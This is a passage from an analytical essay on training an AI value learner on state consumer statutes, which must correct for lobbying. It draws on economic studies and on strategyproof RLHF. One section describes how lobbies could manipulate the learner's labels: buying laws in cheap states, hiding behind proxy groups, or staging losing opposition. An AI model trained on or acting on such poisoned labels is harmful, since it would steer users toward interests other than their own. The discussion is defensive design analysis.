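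States that refuse the act also provide evidence. A ratio of 4/3 would result if the association could get its act through 80 percent of legislatures when the practice was a mistake and 60 percent when it wasn't. Suppose it tried in all fifty states and succeeded in thirty. That is 60 percent, the rate expected if the practice wasn't a mistake. Each refusal halves the odds that the practice is a mistake, so if all fifty states decided independently, the twenty refusals would far outweigh the thirty adoptions, and the estimate would fall below 1 percent. A learner that counted statutes but ignored failed bills would instead become confident that the practice was a mistake.

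Plagiarism-detection software can find many of the copies, but it can't show whether the legislators who borrowed the wording checked the facts. Some may have waited to see how the act worked elsewhere, which would make their copying better informed than the original decision. Committee reports, hearings and amendments may help, since legislators who held hearings and changed the act probably did more thinking of their own than those who passed it unaltered in a week.

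### Recovering officials' weights

Economists have been estimating numbers like b and c for half a century, though mostly for decisions other than consumer statutes. According to Econlib, a Berkeley graduate student asked the economist Daniel McFadden in 1965 for help with data on where California's highway department had put freeways. McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, developed a method for inferring an organization's implicit rule from its choices. In a second article with the same title, McFadden (1976) applied the method to the department's routes, testing how the department weighed costs and benefits and whether politics influenced it. The department acted as if it followed the inferred rule, which may differ from anything its officials had in mind.

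*The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) comes closer to what a learner would need. The law required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to weigh each pesticide's risks against its benefits. The economists collected the agency's decisions from 1975 to 1989 on 19 pesticides that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. The agency decided separately for each crop, so there were 245 decisions, 39 percent of them cancellations. The economists estimated how the chance of a cancellation depended on the risks, the growers' losses from a ban, and which groups had sent in comments.

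The agency was more likely to cancel a use of a pesticide if it posed a higher risk to the people who applied it, and less likely if growers stood to lose more. Comments from environmental groups raised the chance of cancellation, and comments from growers or academics lowered it. Intervention by an environmental group had about twice the effect of intervention by a growers' group, although growers and academics together outweighed the environmentalists.

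The estimates imply that the agency acted as if preventing one cancer was worth $35 million among people who applied pesticides and $60,000 among people who ate the food. In one version of the model, each extra lifetime cancer per million people applying a pesticide raised the agency's score for cancellation by 0.00067, and each $1 million of growers' annual losses lowered it by 0.066. One cancer a year among 10,000 workers with 35-year careers amounts to a lifetime risk of 3,500 per million. That risk raised the score by about 2.3, as much as $35 million of losses lowered it.

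When Cropper and colleagues added the groups' comments to the model, the estimated value of avoiding a worker's cancer changed little, from about $32 million to between $36 million and $39 million. A learner can therefore sometimes allow for lobbying without losing its estimate of how officials respond to harm. But the effect of danger to marine life stopped being statistically significant. Environmental groups were more likely to comment on pesticides that endangered marine life, so the model could no longer separate the agency's response to the groups from its response to the danger.

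Pesticide manufacturers posed the same problem as the national lobby because they commented on virtually every decision. The economists had almost no decisions without the manufacturers' comments to compare, so they could not estimate the manufacturers' influence. They also could not see most of the lobbying that happened before the official comment period. In a label model, both kinds of influence would end up in a or s<sub>i</sub> and look like the government's own judgment.

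The weights also describe the agency's conduct without justifying it. A learner that treated them as values would conclude that a farm worker's cancer matters nearly 600 times as much as a shopper's. Cropper and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap. Each worker faced a much larger risk, and officials may have known that the estimates of risk from food were too high.

Estimates of a lobby's influence can also depend heavily on the model. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, studied American barriers to imports in 1983, using a theory by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman in which a government maximizes

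G = βW + (1 − β)C

where W is the welfare of the population and C is the total that lobbies contribute. They estimated β at 0.98, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.97 to 0.99. A government with that β would need $49 in contributions to make up for each dollar of harm to the public. In an earlier draft, Goldberg and Maggi (1997) had put the weight on welfare at between 50 and 88 times the weight on contributions.

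Labels from such a government would hardly need discounting. But Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, showed that a government could produce similar results without selling protection at all. They simulated a country that set quotas whenever imports passed a certain level, but only for organized industries. The standard method, applied to this simulated data, gave estimates consistent with Grossman and Helpman's theory. The method also uses contributions mainly to decide which industries count as organized, so the small size of the contributions doesn't directly affect the estimate. If a lobby can give $1 million and receive a barrier that costs the public $10 million, the government must value a dollar of contributions at least ten times as highly as a dollar of welfare. Imai and colleagues cite a study of foreign lobbies seeking lower American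 tariffs that did use the amounts, and it found that the government valued contributions five times as much as welfare.

A designer should therefore test the label model the same way, by generating artificial statutes from a rival explanation, such as legislatures copying their neighbours. If those statutes produced the same c as statutes generated by lobbying, the estimate of c from real statutes would be little evidence of lobbying.

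Plans that officials rejected can also provide evidence. *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* (Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) compares the high-speed rail plan that California voters approved in 2008 with alternative station placements. If planners passed over a design that would have raised incomes but lost votes, a researcher can infer the minimum weight they put on votes. The paper finds that the planners cared a great deal about votes. Planners indifferent to votes would have put the stations nearer the big cities, doubling the projected economic gains. A learner could treat rejected amendments similarly. If legislators voted down a version of a licensing law that would have prevented just as many fires while admitting more electricians, they probably had aims besides preventing fires.

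### Checks from outside the legislature

Besides modelling the lobbies, a learner could look for judgments that the lobbies had less chance to influence. Courts are one source, as in Kanazawa's licensing cases, but American courts now rarely ask whether such a law serves the public.

Foreign law is useful when the sponsor exists in only one country, or is much stronger there. If countries with few dairy farmers had also taxed margarine, the American tax would look less like a favour to the dairy industry. Foreign law is less useful when the same group has the same interests everywhere. Dentists in any country would gain from a ban on whitening kiosks, so ten national bans might all reflect the interests of one profession. Countries also differ in which choices are dangerous. A loan that ruins people without health insurance may be harmless where hospitals are free.

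A repeal is most informative if the law's sponsors were still strong when they lost. In the table above, the absence of a law despite a strong sponsor lowers the estimated probability of a mistake from 30 percent to 9 percent. But if a law is repealed because its sponsors have shrunk or moved on, the repeal is mainly evidence that z has changed. So the learner would have to track the sponsors as well as the law. If deaths or defaults rise after a repeal, the law was probably preventing some of them, regardless of who lobbied for it.

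A value learner could avoid politically produced labels altogether by studying what well-informed consumers choose. In a 2015 study, Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues found that the average American shopper chose a national brand for 26 percent of headache-remedy purchases, while pharmacists did so for only 9 percent. Cheaper store brands contain the same active ingredients, so many shoppers were probably paying extra because they didn't know this. A learner could similarly look at whom electricians hire to wire their own houses when the job is too big to do alone, or whether loan officers take out the loans they sell.

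This check needs its own normative assumption, that experts want roughly what everybody else wants and differ only in what they know. It also detects only mistakes that come from ignorance. A doctor who smokes knows the risks better than most people, but her smoking is not evidence that smoking is wise. For mistakes of self-control, a better check is whether people will pay to restrict their own future choices, as the payday borrowers in Indiana would.

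None of these sources covers every practice, but each could supply some anchors, and their errors have different causes. If judges, pharmacists and repentant borrowers all agree, a single lobby is unlikely to be the reason. A designer could also leave out one kind of anchor at a time and see how much the estimate of b changes. If the estimate depended mostly on the court cases, the learner would have replaced the legislators' prejudices with the judges'.

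### When statutes train AI

So far the model covers only lobbying that happened before anyone thought of training AI systems on statutes. If lobbyists know that AI systems learn from statutes, a statute becomes worth more to them. A locksmiths' association wouldn't spend $2 million to obtain a licensing law in a small state if the law would earn its members only $1 million. But suppose AI assistants across the country take the law as evidence that hiring an unlicensed locksmith is a mistake, and steer enough customers towards the association's members to earn them another $5 million. The campaign would then be profitable, and the association would do best to run it in whichever state a law costs least to obtain.

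An estimate of c from old statutes would be too low for laws obtained this way. Discounting would also give sponsors a reason to hide. If an association paid a consumer group to campaign for it, the measured z would fall and the learner would trust the resulting law more. A sponsor might even pay someone to oppose the law publicly and lose, because in the table a law that passes against a strong opponent raises the estimate to 74 percent, while one with a strong sponsor raises it to only 43 percent.

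Computer scientists have studied a related problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare an AI system's outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider labelers who want different things and may misreport their preferences to influence the system. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a result she likes better by misreporting, whatever the other labelers report. If J<sub>i</sub> is how much labeler i values the system's resulting behaviour, then on average

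J<sub>i</sub>(honest report, others' reports) ≥ J<sub>i</sub>(any other report, others' reports)

Both existing methods that the paper examines fail this test. The paper shows that a single dishonest labeler can make the system almost arbitrarily bad for the group under one of them. She claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, which gives her extra influence over the features that do matter.

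They also proved that a strategyproof method, meaning one that gives labelers no reason to lie, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare with k labelers. With fifty labelers, that is 2 percent. The proof treats the labelers as voters and uses a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections, which says that any strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter is disastrous if all the others want the opposite, and two fixed options may both be worthless.

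To escape this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the system's behaviour by several numerical features and assume that the system can adjust each one without giving anything up on the others. Their algorithm uses each labeler's comparisons to estimate how much she values each feature, with a margin of error, and then takes the median of the labelers' values for each feature. Finally, it chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians the margins of error allow.

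The median discourages exaggeration. Suppose five labelers rate a feature's importance at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. The mean is 3.8 and the median is 3. If the last labeler claims 900 instead of 9, the mean jumps to 182 but the median stays at 3. Because the algorithm estimates the ratings from limited data, a labeler may still gain a little by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. With enough labelers, and enough comparisons from each, the system approaches the best possible behaviour.

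A learner could take medians across states in the same way, so that one captured legislature could not distort a label by passing an extreme law. But the median protects only against a minority of captured legislatures. An association that gets its model act passed in 26 states controls the median of all fifty, and some acts have passed in more states than that. The algorithm also needs a lot of data. The guaranteed limit on its loss has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where d is the number of features, k is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. With fifty labelers, the second part falls to the size of the first only when each has made 125,000 comparisons, leaving aside constants and how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours. No legislature makes that many decisions, though the algorithm may do better than its guarantee.

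The impossibility result applies less directly to mistake labels. It concerns a system that is meant to serve the average of people's preferences but relies on their own reports, which nobody else can check. A mistake label is a claim about the buyer, and anchors can test some of these claims. A learner could stop trusting a state whose laws repeatedly failed those tests, so a legislature or lobby that cared about its influence would have some reason to be accurate. That incentive would be weakest for practices without anchors, and sponsors would learn which practices those were.

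Companies that build learners also have interests in legislation. In 2026, AI companies backed two California bills on outside scrutiny of their products: SB 813, on independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. They may well have thought the bills were good policy, and their support is no evidence that they planned to train anything on the bills. But a developer that lobbies for a statute and also decides how its system measures lobbying could keep its own lobbying from counting toward the discount. It would be safer for someone else to choose the anchors and publish them along with the values of z.

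### Trying it on real statutes

No published study appears to have fitted such a model to consumer statutes to learn which choices are mistakes. Nay left open how a machine should weight different laws. Political scientists and economists have estimated parts of the model, such as the effect of small banks on securities laws or of professional associations on licensing, but they wanted to explain the laws and treated the hidden m<sub>i</sub> at most as a variable to control for.

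Much of the data exists. Meier's 22 consumer laws in fifty states would give a learner 1,100 decisions, and Carollo and colleagues have dates for more than 200 occupations. Measures of lobbying are less complete, especially for older laws and for bills that never reached a vote. Anchors are scarcer still, so a researcher who tried the method would probably spend most of her time establishing, for each practice, whether people were choosing badly.

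She could then hide half of the anchors, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicted the hidden ones. She should compare its predictions with those from a simple count of how many states restrict each practice, and with a guess that ignores statutes. If the model beat the count, allowing for lobbies would have been worthwhile. If neither beat the guess, a learner would do better to study consumers directly than to use the statutes.
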